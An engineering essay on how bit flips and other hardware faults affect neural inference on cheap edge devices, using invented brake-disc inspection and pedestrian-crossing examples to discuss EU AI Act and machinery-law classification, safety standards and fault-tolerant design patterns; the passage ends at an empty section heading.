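# Hardware fault and tamper resistance for neural inference on low-cost devices in factories and transport

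## Neural inference on cheap devices, and how the hardware fails

Edge inference means running a trained neural network on a device next to the sensor instead of on a remote server. The sensor is often a camera, mounted above a conveyor in a factory or on a pole at a road junction. The device takes in an image and returns a class or a list of detections, and another machine acts on the result. Some device failures are hard to notice because the device keeps returning results on time and in the right format, even though they are wrong. In *One Bit-flip Away from Collapse*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) review how this happens and warn that accidental faults and deliberate attacks can both severely degrade such a system.

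The harm a failure can cause depends on what the neural network is used for. A safety function keeps the risk of injury acceptable, and its failure can directly raise that risk. Anyone who wants to give a safety function to a neural network on a cheap chip has to write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Implementing the safety function and writing its assurance case both begin with the hardware.

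### The devices

An inference stick plugs into a USB port and does a neural network's arithmetic for a small host computer. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) describes one with a few control processors, sixteen vector processors, dedicated neural engines and some working memory on a die about 8 mm square. The stick has no fan, and Intel publishes no way to read its internal state.

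Small neural processors can run neural networks as a component on the circuit board. Google's Edge TPU performs 4 trillion operations a second on 2 watts, according to *Coral TPU Edge SMT Accelerator Module*, a product page from the distributor Mouser. Some microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances and machine controls, now contain a neural processor too. One of them, the STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics, runs YOLOv8n, a small network that finds people and their posture, at 26 images a second, according to slides hosted by the electronics magazine Elektor.

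Embedded GPU modules are larger and faster. Cognex (2026), a maker of factory vision equipment, sells an inspection controller that runs its networks on an NVIDIA Jetson module, without an external PC. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced a new entry-level module, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, with 78 trillion operations a second and 8 GB of memory. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 For Edge AI Robotics* (2026) reports that it is expected to go on sale in the first half of 2027.

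Low-cost devices vary widely in price, and some of the price buys fault resistance. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, from July 2026, lists the existing Orin Nano 8GB at $399 in bulk, the much larger AGX Orin 64GB at $2,999 and the industrial version of the AGX Orin at $3,199. According to NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI*, the industrial version adds error-correcting memory, widens the temperature range from −25 to 80 °C to −40 to 85 °C, and extends the operating life from five years to ten. Its peak speed is about a tenth lower. The $200 premium is small relative to the price of the AGX Orin, but the industrial version is far too expensive for a designer with a $399 budget.

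*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) lists the usual reasons for putting the neural network beside the sensor: shorter delays, better privacy, less network traffic and independence from a constant connection. A production line cannot wait for a slow reply from a server, and a junction has to keep working when its data link goes down.

### The brake-disc line and the pedestrian crossing

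The worked examples use two invented systems. One is a brake-disc line, where a camera and a classifier check 2 castings a second, or 7,200 an hour, and an ejector removes those classified as cracked. One casting in 1,000 is actually cracked, which is about 7 an hour.

At the pedestrian crossing, a roadside camera runs 10 inferences a second, or 36,000 an hour. While people are still on the road, the device sends the signal controller a request to delay the green light for traffic. Neither system exists, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

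### One image, from sensor to action

Suppose the brake-disc line uses an STM32N6. Before the first casting arrives, a compiler on an engineer's computer prepares the network for the chip. Its output includes the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, and the settings, which specify what each hardware unit computes and which memory addresses it reads and writes. The instructions are the program code that runs the whole sequence.

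The STM32N6 has no internal flash memory, so its instructions are stored in an external flash chip and a boot program copies them into internal memory at power-on, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to build an AI application from scratch on the NUCLEO-N657X0-Q*. The weights can stay in external flash. When the bird-sound project BirdNET put its own network on this chip, it streamed the weights from external flash into the neural processor during each inference and kept the intermediate results in internal memory. A designer would do this because some networks don't fit in the chip's 4.2 MB of internal memory. YOLOv8n, for example, needs 5.94 MB, of which 3.35 MB is weights and 2.59 MB is intermediate results.

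When a casting passes under the camera, its image is stored in internal memory as a grid of small integers. The network is too big for the neural processor to run all at once, so the compiler has split it into steps, which STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU concepts* calls epochs. In each epoch, the settings are loaded into the hardware units, transfer engines fetch the weights and input data, the arithmetic units multiply and add, and the intermediate results, called activations, return to memory. The neural processor keeps no internal state from one epoch to the next, so each epoch depends entirely on what the memory holds. The last epoch produces two scores, one for "sound" and one for "cracked". Ordinary software on the main processor compares them and, if "cracked" scores higher, switches the output line that fires the ejector.

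How long the damage from a bit flip lasts depends on where the flip occurs. A wrong activation lasts only until the next image overwrites it, but a wrong weight, instruction or setting in working memory stays until something writes the correct value back. If the copy in external flash is wrong, a restart loads the error again.

A corrupted weight could stay in the Edge TPU's memory for a very long time. The chip has roughly 8 MB of internal memory for the model, and according to *Edge TPU Compiler*, from Google's Coral brand, the software reuses the weights already there as long as a 64-bit token identifying the model matches. A match confirms that the right model is in memory, but not that its weights are intact. A camera that runs a single model around the clock would not ordinarily reload it.

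### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a physical event or flaw, an error is the wrong value it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that follows. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training large language models, describes this chain. The chain can stop at any stage, so not every fault causes a failure.

A transient fault passes and leaves the chip undamaged. The classic cause is a particle strike. A neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, frees electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of it collects at a transistor, a bit flips, which is called a soft error. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching silent miscalculation, uses "transient" only for particle strikes. Work on edge devices uses the word more broadly. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) includes voltage fluctuations, heat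 under sustained load and timing violations, in which a signal arrives too late for its clock tick because the designer has set the voltage too low or the clock speed too high. *AFarePart* (2025) adds noisy connections and electromagnetic interference. The broader definition is more useful in a factory, where a big motor can pull down the supply voltage as it starts and welding equipment radiates interference.

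Intermittent faults come and go because a physical weakness causes errors only under certain conditions. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) gives increased electrical resistance as an example cause. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes marginal circuits that fail only at particular voltages or clock frequencies. These faults are hard to diagnose. A device in a roadside cabinet might produce errors on hot afternoons, then pass every test in a cool workshop.

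*LLM-PRISM* traces permanent faults to defects that production tests miss, weak structures that break early in use, and ageing. One ageing mechanism is electromigration, in which current slowly carries metal atoms out of a wire. Others make transistors slower over the years. A permanent fault can leave a bit stuck, so that it always reads as 0, or always as 1, whatever the circuit writes to it. Reloading the model repairs a soft error in a weight but not a stuck memory cell.

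Hardware failure rates are usually given in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures expected in one billion hours of operation. A FIT budget that counts only soft errors from cosmic rays leaves out silicon defects and ageing. In its data centres, Meta (2025) reports silent corruption, often from silicon defects, in about one device per thousand, and soft errors in about one per million. These figures can't be converted into FIT for a camera, because the chips are different and Meta states no period, but they are a good reason to ask a supplier about defects and ageing too.

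### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Take a weight of 0.5. In the 32-bit floating-point format, one bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold the exponent *e* and 23 bits hold the fraction *m*. Breier and colleagues give the value as

v = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

For a weight of 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is zero. Flipping the leading 0 of *e* changes it to 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

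The 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number *q* between −128 and 127. Many weights share a scale *S* and an offset *Z*, and the real value is *S* × (*q* − *Z*). With *S* = 0.01 and *Z* = 0, the weight 0.5 is stored as *q* = 50, or 00110010 in binary. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128, which changes *q* to −78 and the weight to −0.78.

| Flipped bit | 32-bit float, originally 0.5 | 8-bit integer, originally 0.5 |
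|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | 0.50000006 | 0.51 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| Highest bit after the sign | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.14 |

No single flip can move this integer weight by more than 1.28. One flip in the float can produce a number that outweighs every other term in the sums it enters, or that overflows into infinity and then into "not a number", a marker for an undefined result that spreads through later arithmetic. Breier and colleagues found that this caused the collapse of floating-point networks in their experiments, while integer networks generally kept much more of their accuracy. Many small devices require the safer integer format anyway. Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* requires conversion to 8 bits, and the neural processor in the STM32N6 has no floating-point hardware. The protection is only partial, because the scale *S* is also a stored number, and an error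 in it changes every weight that shares it.

A single bit flip is also the simplest case. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside the logic of a production-class GPU and found that most of the bit-flip patterns in the results involved more than one bit. The choice of which bit to flip matters a great deal in a test, because flipping a low bit changes a value less than flipping a high one. *AFarePart* flips only the lowest bits, on the grounds that these errors are more frequent in low-power systems. That may hold for some causes, but in ordinary memory the cells for the top and bottom bits are built alike, and a neutron is as likely to hit either. A network that survives a lowest-bit test may still fail when higher bits flip.

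### Four outcomes

*PHOENIX* lists three possible results of an error in a running program: no effect, silent data corruption, or a crash or unresponsive system. For a device that keeps one model in memory for weeks, silent corruption should be divided into temporary and lasting kinds, which makes four outcomes. Kučerák and colleagues saw all four when they disturbed a Neural Compute Stick 2 with magnetic pulses.

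**No effect.** The flipped bit doesn't change the scores, or changes them too little to alter which class scores highest. Kučerák and colleagues put a trial in this group if accuracy over 512 images stayed within one percentage point of normal. That margin is about five images, so the flipped bit may still have caused a few wrong answers in these trials.

**Silent data corruption** occurs when the device returns a wrong result with no error message. On the brake-disc line, the device misjudges one casting and judges the next correctly. At the crossing, one wrong answer lasts a tenth of a second.

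**Persistent corruption** damages the loaded model or its settings and spoils every later inference until someone reloads the model. It is also silent. In the trials on the stick, accuracy fell from above 70% to below 5% and stayed there. Reloading the model restored it every time, which suggests corrupted data rather than a damaged chip. In some trials the network gave the same class to every image. On the brake-disc line, that could look like normal operation, because a classifier stuck on "sound" would classify 999 of every 1,000 castings correctly while letting some 7 cracked discs an hour past the ejector.

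**Device hang.** The device stops answering, which a timeout can detect. In the experiments, the host computer waited 5 seconds before cutting the power to the stick and restarting it. Five seconds covers 10 castings on the line and 50 inferences at the crossing, so both systems need a plan for that gap, even though a hang is the most visible outcome.

### A perfect chip still misclassifies

Most wrong answers from a neural network are model errors, in which the hardware works correctly and computes exactly what the network specifies, but the network is wrong. Before disturbing the stick, Kučerák and colleagues measured the accuracy of their three networks on it, using a task with 1,000 categories of everyday images. The networks put the right category first for 71%, 72% and 78% of the images. Accuracy may well be higher when a network only has to tell sound castings from cracked ones, but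 some error will remain.

Degraded input is a separate problem that can occur even when the network and chip are good. Oil on the lens, a failed lamp, low sun or heavy rain can produce an image that does not show what the network needs. A broken camera is a hardware fault, but for the inference device it is also a case of degraded input.

An engineer can often tell these apart by saving the image and running it again, first on the same device and then on a healthy one with a fresh copy of the model.

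| Cause of the wrong answer | Same image, same device | Same image, healthy device | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault in an activation | Right | Right | None for that image |
| Persistent corruption | Usually wrong | Right | Reload the model |
| Permanent fault | Usually wrong | Right | Replace the device |
| Model error | Wrong | Wrong | Retrain or redesign the network |
| Degraded input | Wrong | Wrong | Fix the lens, the lighting or the camera |

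This check can miss intermittent faults unless the engineer also reproduces the heat or supply voltage present when the error occurred. Model error and degraded input look identical in the two repeat runs, but a new, clean photograph of the same casting usually shows which one was responsible. At the crossing, the engineer can't retake the photograph because the pedestrian has gone.

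## Deciding whether the inference is a safety function, and which rules apply

A camera that grades the coating on a brake disc and one that checks the disc for cracks may use the same chip and suffer the same bit flips, but they need different treatment because their errors have different consequences. The engineer has to work out those consequences before choosing any protection, since they largely determine which laws and standards apply and how much evidence the assurance case needs.

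### Following a wrong answer to its end

The analysis starts with the harm each kind of error could cause, since most outputs can be wrong in more than one way. On the brake-disc line, passing a cracked casting sends a dangerous part onward, while rejecting a sound one only wastes a disc. At the crossing, missing a pedestrian can give traffic its green light too early, and detecting one who isn't there holds up the queue. A device hang needs its own entry because its effect depends on what the ejector or the signal controller does when no answer arrives.

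Who is harmed mainly affects which law applies. Machinery rules protect people near the machine. A driver whose brake disc breaks has to rely on product liability law, and a pedestrian has to rely on the rules for road signals.

The time between the wrong answer and a possible injury determines what can still prevent the injury. Suppose the crossing is 12 metres wide and has a fixed clearance time of 10 seconds, based on a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second. Someone walking at 0.8 metres a second needs 15 seconds. If the camera fails to detect that person, the clearance time ends while they still have 4 metres to cross, and only the drivers can prevent a collision.

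A cracked disc may take months to break, which leaves time for another check or a recall, but also for errors to accumulate. A classifier stuck on "sound" for an eight-hour shift passes about 58 cracked discs, and the factory would have to recall 57,600 discs to find them.

The last step is to consider other barriers, counting only those that still work when the camera is wrong. A later crack test that catches nine in ten of those 58 discs would leave about 6, as long as the factory keeps running it. If a plant manager drops the test because the camera has performed so well, the camera becomes the main protection for drivers, even though its software hasn't changed.

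Inference is a safety function if its failure could injure someone and it is one of the measures that keep that risk acceptable.

### Three uses

Inspection that only sorts products is not a safety function, because a wrong coating grade leads to a complaint or a wasted disc. The ejector could crush a hand, but a guard and an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when the guard opens) deal with that hazard whatever the classifier decides. If a designer removes the guard and relies on the camera to hold the ejector back, the inference becomes a safety function.

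**Inspection where a missed defect puts a dangerous part into a vehicle.** The harm is severe and falls on people outside the factory. If a reliable crack test follows the camera inspection, that test provides most of the protection, and the camera mainly saves the factory the cost of processing bad castings. The brake-disc line has no later test, so its classifier is a safety function.

**Detection that stops a machine or changes a signal.** A camera that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell is the clearest case of inference serving as a safety function, because the robot can strike the person within a second and there may be little else to prevent it.

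The pedestrian crossing is a less obvious case because the camera only adds time to a fixed minimum. The extra time is a convenience for people who walk at the assumed speed, but it is the main protection for slower walkers, who are the reason for installing the camera. The detection is therefore a safety function, and it becomes more important if the road authority later shortens the fixed time because the camera can extend it.

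### Safety components in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its technical requirements only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets its legal requirements. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes road traffic.

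Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended these rules and entered into force on 27 July 2026. A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the amendment, a component that fulfils a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property.

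The provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market, decides the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of that purpose includes the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. A supplier that advertises its crossing camera as a way to prevent accidents will struggle to argue later that the camera only improves traffic flow.

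The failure test applies whatever the provider intended. In the European Commission's example, an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not. The draft counts false positives, false negatives, late answers and loss of availability as malfunctions, so it covers silent data corruption and device hangs. Purely financial loss doesn't count as endangerment, so the coating grader doesn't meet the test.

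The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of quality control, along with those used for user assistance, performance optimisation and similar purposes. Under Article 6(1b), the exclusion doesn't apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A factory therefore can't use the exclusion for a crack detector just because the quality department owns it.

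Even so, the crack detector is probably not high-risk in the legal sense. The draft guidelines describe a safety component as part of a regulated product, and the camera is part of an inspection machine, not the car. Inspection machines are not among the products that need a stricter assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. A lawyer could point out that Article 6(1b) protects anyone's health, including a motorist's, but the condition about third-party assessment would still apply. On this reading, the legal category depends on the type of product and leaves out this route to injury. The engineer should still treat crack detection as a safety function, because the camera's failure could kill someone on a motorway.

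The guidelines also deserve some caution because the European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. The draft's general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A camera that stops a machine

The European Commission lists a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop as an example of a safety component. Until July 2026, the AI Act's technical requirements would have applied directly to such a system. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. As a rule, only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products. The vision system can still be a high-risk AI system, but its technical requirements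 will come from machinery law.

The Commission has to write those duties into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, through secondary legislation called delegated acts. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity, and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the acts contain.

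The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. If the delegated acts arrive at the last permitted moment, new machines will spend about eighteen months under the Regulation without its AI-specific requirements. Two of its existing requirements already bear on faults and tampering:

- Point 1.1.9 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to identify software and data that are critical for safety and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software. A network's weights and settings fit this description if a safety function depends on them. The standard EN 50742 supplies technical detail on this point.
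- Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand their operating stresses and outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. A fault in the hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.

The wording of point 1.2.1 is strict enough that manufacturers can't use the common defence of citing the network's accuracy on test images when asked about bit flips, because that figure is for a chip without faults.

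The assessment route depends on which part of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the product. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturer may assess them internally if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. These must be assessed by a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority.

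It is unclear whether a network with fixed weights belongs in Part A or Part B. It doesn't evolve in use, which favours Part B, but an assessor might argue that its behaviour evolved during training. A manufacturer should get a notified body's written view before freezing the design. The AI Act classification is the same either way, because the European Commission counts products on both lists as meeting the third-party assessment condition, even where the manufacturer may assess them internally.

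A factory that builds its own robot cell takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that adds a camera to an existing machine can also take on these duties if the change creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures.

### A camera that changes a signal

The crossing camera is assessed under Article 6(2) of the AI Act. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* includes, as an example, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly, but excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything on the street. The crossing camera adjusts the lights, so it looks like a high-risk system.

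The European Commission's explanations are hard to reconcile. It excludes the flow-analysis platform because the infrastructure can work without it, yet it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, while accepting that bridge management doesn't need it. It compares that system to an emergency button. Direct action against a danger seems to matter more than whether the infrastructure can run without the system. On that basis, the crossing camera stays in, even if a supplier objects that the junction would still work without it.

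Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who operates it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that, under the draft guidelines, a system counts only if the body using it is a designated "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work, so the same camera could be high-risk when a regional road authority uses it but fall outside this part of the Act when a small town council does.

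According to McCann FitzGerald, operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation and can instead require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. A supplier that wants to sell to large road authorities should therefore design for the high-risk case.

For the crossing, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply directly. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise in its surroundings or inside it, which clearly includes soft errors in the weights. The article mentions redundancy and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience.

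Article 15's cybersecurity part requires the system to resist unauthorised people who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks such as poisoned training data and images made to fool a network. It does not name electromagnetic fault injection, but the general wording is broad enough to include it. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but does not establish compliance with the part on accidental faults.

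Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" but sets no failure rate. That gives an assessor little to measure against, so numerical targets have to come from functional-safety standards.

### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as the crossing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classified through Annex I. According to the Omnibus, the rules were delayed because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates are fixed, and *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension if the standards are late again.

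Vehicle type-approval laws are in Section B, as machinery law now is, so the AI Act's technical requirements don't apply directly to a network inside a car. They apply once the EU writes them into vehicle law. This qualifies an example from ERTICO, a partnership for intelligent transport, which says the August 2028 date covers vehicle safety components.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The grace period covers the whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a crossing camera in November 2027 can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. The recital that explains this sets no threshold for a significant change, so a supplier that retrains the network on winter images should record why it thinks the change is or isn't significant.

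Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Public authorities run most road crossings, so the grace period for a typical crossing camera lasts at most two years and eight months.

### When a cracked disc reaches the road

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is the law most directly relevant to the brake-disc line. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished car.

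A cracked disc is defective whether the camera missed it because of a bit flip, a model error or oil on the lens. The disc maker can't avoid the injured driver's claim by blaming the camera supplier, although it may try to recover its costs from that supplier afterwards. The Directive also counts software as a product, so a victim could in principle claim against the supplier of the inspection software. The victim would have to show that a defect in the software caused the injury, which would be very difficult if the cause was a soft error that vanished months earlier.

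A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the product defective if the defendant fails to do so, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. Inspection records therefore matter, because a factory that stores each image with the model version and the result can later rerun the images on a healthy device and find out which discs the camera missed. The same records may also prove that the factory ignored a warning.

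The Directive imposes financial liability but sets no design requirements for inspection systems. Because liability doesn't depend on fault, following a standard is not in itself a defence once a disc is shown to be defective.

### The United States and Britain

US law also focuses on defective parts that get past inspection. A manufacturer that determines that a vehicle or piece of vehicle equipment has a safety-related defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. Injured people can sue under state product liability law. Neither the reporting rule nor product liability law requires approval of the factory's inspection camera.

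Federal workplace rules require employers to guard dangerous machines, but the US has no general equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment before a machine goes on sale.

For crossings, the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices bases the clearance time on a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) a second and allows automatic detection of pedestrians to adjust that time. The US therefore permits this use, but without an equivalent of Article 15.

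Britain's Puffin crossings have performed the same function since the 1990s, using sensors to hold traffic for slow pedestrians. The early sensors did not use neural networks. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective products without proof of fault, much as EU law does.

### What the standards cover

An EU regulation applies directly as law, while a directive becomes law through national legislation. Standards are usually voluntary. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Other standards may still be good evidence of sound engineering, and customers often require them by contract.

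| Standard | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry, graded SIL 1 to 4 | Voluntary, with no presumption under EU machinery law. The second edition dates from 2010, and work on a third was under way in 2025 |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls, graded PL a to e | Gives a presumption under the old Machinery Directive. It needs a separate listing under the new Regulation |
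| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, graded ASIL A to D | Voluntary, but car makers commonly require it of suppliers. The second edition dates from 2018 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, as an addition to ISO 26262 | Published in December 2024. Voluntary |
| EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 | Railway safety management, software and signalling electronics | Mandatory for certifying train-control equipment under EU rail rules. EN 50716, from 2023, replaces EN 50128 |
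| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Published in January 2024. Guidance only, with no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Planned successor to TR 5469, with requirements, guidance and examples | A draft in 2025. An assessor should check its stage before citing a clause |

EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised AI standards were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, a manufacturer may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

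For the robot-cell camera, ISO 13849-1 applies to the stop function, and IEC 61496 adds requirements for sensors that detect people. The crossing camera is harder to classify. ISO 26262 covers electronics in vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a camera on a pole, and the railway standards cover a camera at a level crossing only if it is part of the railway's signalling. For an ordinary road junction, EN 12675 sets functional-safety requirements for the signal controller, and IEC 61508 is the natural choice for the camera.

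No functional-safety standard in the table clearly covers the brake-disc line. A disc is a mechanical part, and the inspection system never goes into the vehicle. Car makers usually require their suppliers to follow IATF 16949, a quality-management standard that covers measurement systems but sets no target for random hardware faults. The engineer can borrow the methods and numerical targets of IEC 61508, provided they present this as a choice in the assurance case and don't claim formal compliance.

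A table in Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, but people sometimes misread it as a ban on neural networks. The standard doesn't prohibit a network that detects people or cracks, but it gives little help with training data and model errors. TR 5469 was written to address that gap, and its system patterns are useful in design, but it contains no requirements, so an assessor can't certify anything against it.

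### Uses, rules, dates and duties

| Use | Rule | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting discs by coating | Machinery Regulation, for the machine as a whole | 20 January 2027 | Protect people from the conveyor and ejector. The grading network has no high-risk duties |
| Finding cracks in brake discs | Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people injured by a defective disc, without proof of fault |
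| Stopping a robot when a person enters | Machinery Regulation, Annex III points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | 20 January 2027 | Protect safety software and data from corruption, and prevent hardware faults from creating a hazard |
| Stopping a robot when a person enters | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Meet the added requirements for high-risk AI |
| Extending crossing time, for a critical entity | AI Act, Annex III point 2 and Article 15 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for existing systems intended for public authorities | Achieve appropriate accuracy, and resist faults and attacks throughout the system's life |
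| Extending crossing time, for any other operator | National rules on road signals and liability | Already in force | Meet the signal rules. The draft guidelines add no high-risk duties |
| Safety function inside a vehicle | Vehicle type-approval law | When the EU adds AI requirements to it | Meet type-approval rules now and the AI requirements once they apply |

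## Designing the system so that one wrong inference does not cause harm

The law may require a system to withstand faults, but the designer still decides how much the system depends on the neural network. If the system keeps a wrong answer from hurting anyone, the designer can use a cheaper, less protected device.

The ISO/IEC guidance document TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three arrangements: a detection mechanism that can switch the system away from an unreliable AI component, a supervision function that can keep the system within safe limits, and redundant channels that can check one another. The back-up can be very simple. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes a conventional function that performs less well than the network but is safe, or even a "fail-safe null action", which means doing nothing where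 that is safe. For a camera beside a machine or a road, these ideas lead to four patterns.

### Four patterns

A conventional safety device should protect people independently of the network. A camera in a robot cell might slow the robot when someone approaches, while a laser scanner at floor level stops it if the person comes within reach. The scanner works the same way whatever the camera reports, so a corrupted weight at worst reduces production, and the network can run on any inference stick. This protection is lost if the designer later lets the network shrink the scanner's protective zone.

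**The network may only request the cautious action.** At the pedestrian crossing, the camera can request a longer clearance time but can't reduce it below the fixed 10 seconds. A false detection delays traffic, which the controller can limit by capping the extension, say at 5 seconds. A missed detection leaves the fixed time in place, which is too short for slow walkers, so the safety of this pattern depends on the default used when no request arrives.

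**Two different channels must agree before a risky action.** On the brake-disc line, the risky action is letting a casting through. A second station could strike each casting and analyse the sound, because a crack changes the way metal rings, and the line would release only castings that pass both tests. Suppose the camera misses 2% of cracked castings and the sound test misses 10%. The camera alone lets through about one cracked disc every 7 hours. Using both tests reduces that to one every 69 hours, if their misses are independent. The line would also reject more good castings, about 143 an hour instead of 72 if each test wrongly rejects 1% of them.

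An assessor should question whether the checks fail independently. Comparing two sticks that run the same network on the same image exposes a soft error in one of them, but it misses errors caused by the model or by oil on the lens, because these affect both sticks. The acoustic test shares neither the lens nor the training data, although a dip in the supply voltage could still disturb both stations.

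**The network alone performs the safety function.** The brake-disc line currently works this way because it has no second test. The cheap device must then meet every requirement itself: few model errors, few hardware faults, resistance to tampering, and checks that reveal corruption in time.

### What a conflict monitor catches and misses

Traffic engineers have long used an independent unit, called a conflict monitor, to check the signal controller. It checks the lamp outputs and switches the junction to flashing operation if conflicting greens appear. Hill's patent *Multi-channel AC conflict monitor* (1975) describes a version with sensors that detect which lamps have power, logic that looks for forbidden combinations, and a circuit that switches the lamps from their normal sequence to flashing. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region, describes the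 monitor as additional hardware, installed at every intersection, that can override the controller.

Suppose a fault turns on the green light for traffic at the crossing while pedestrians still have their walk signal. The monitor detects power on both lamps, finds the combination on its forbidden list and takes control of the lamps away from the controller. Because it measures power at the lamps, the monitor detects the conflict whether the fault began in the controller's software, its processor or the switches that feed the lamps. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in all directions after such a malfunction. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021) adds that a junction there keeps flashing until a technician can fix the problem.

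A patent application from Reno Agriculture and Electronics extends the list of checks to conflicts between a flashing "don't walk" sign and the other signals. *Systems and Methods for Detecting Yellow Trap Sequences* adds a check for a subtler danger, in which a driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic gets a yellow light, assumes the oncoming drivers have one too, and turns in front of cars that still have green.

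The monitor can also fail, so it needs its own tests. The Washington State transport department has a test method for the monitor supplied with each controller cabinet (WSDOT, 2024). Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) requires a police officer to control traffic during a field test.

A conflict monitor gives good protection against a faulty controller, but it can't detect a fault that leaves the lamp circuits in a permitted state. For example, Jefferson County warns that a crash or a strong wind can rotate a signal head so that the wrong drivers see its light. The monitor also gives no protection against a faulty camera. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian who is still 4 metres from the kerb, the controller ends the clearance after 10 seconds, shows pedestrians a red signal and gives traffic a green. These changes happen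 in the correct order, so the monitor detects no fault.

### Safety controllers and emergency stops

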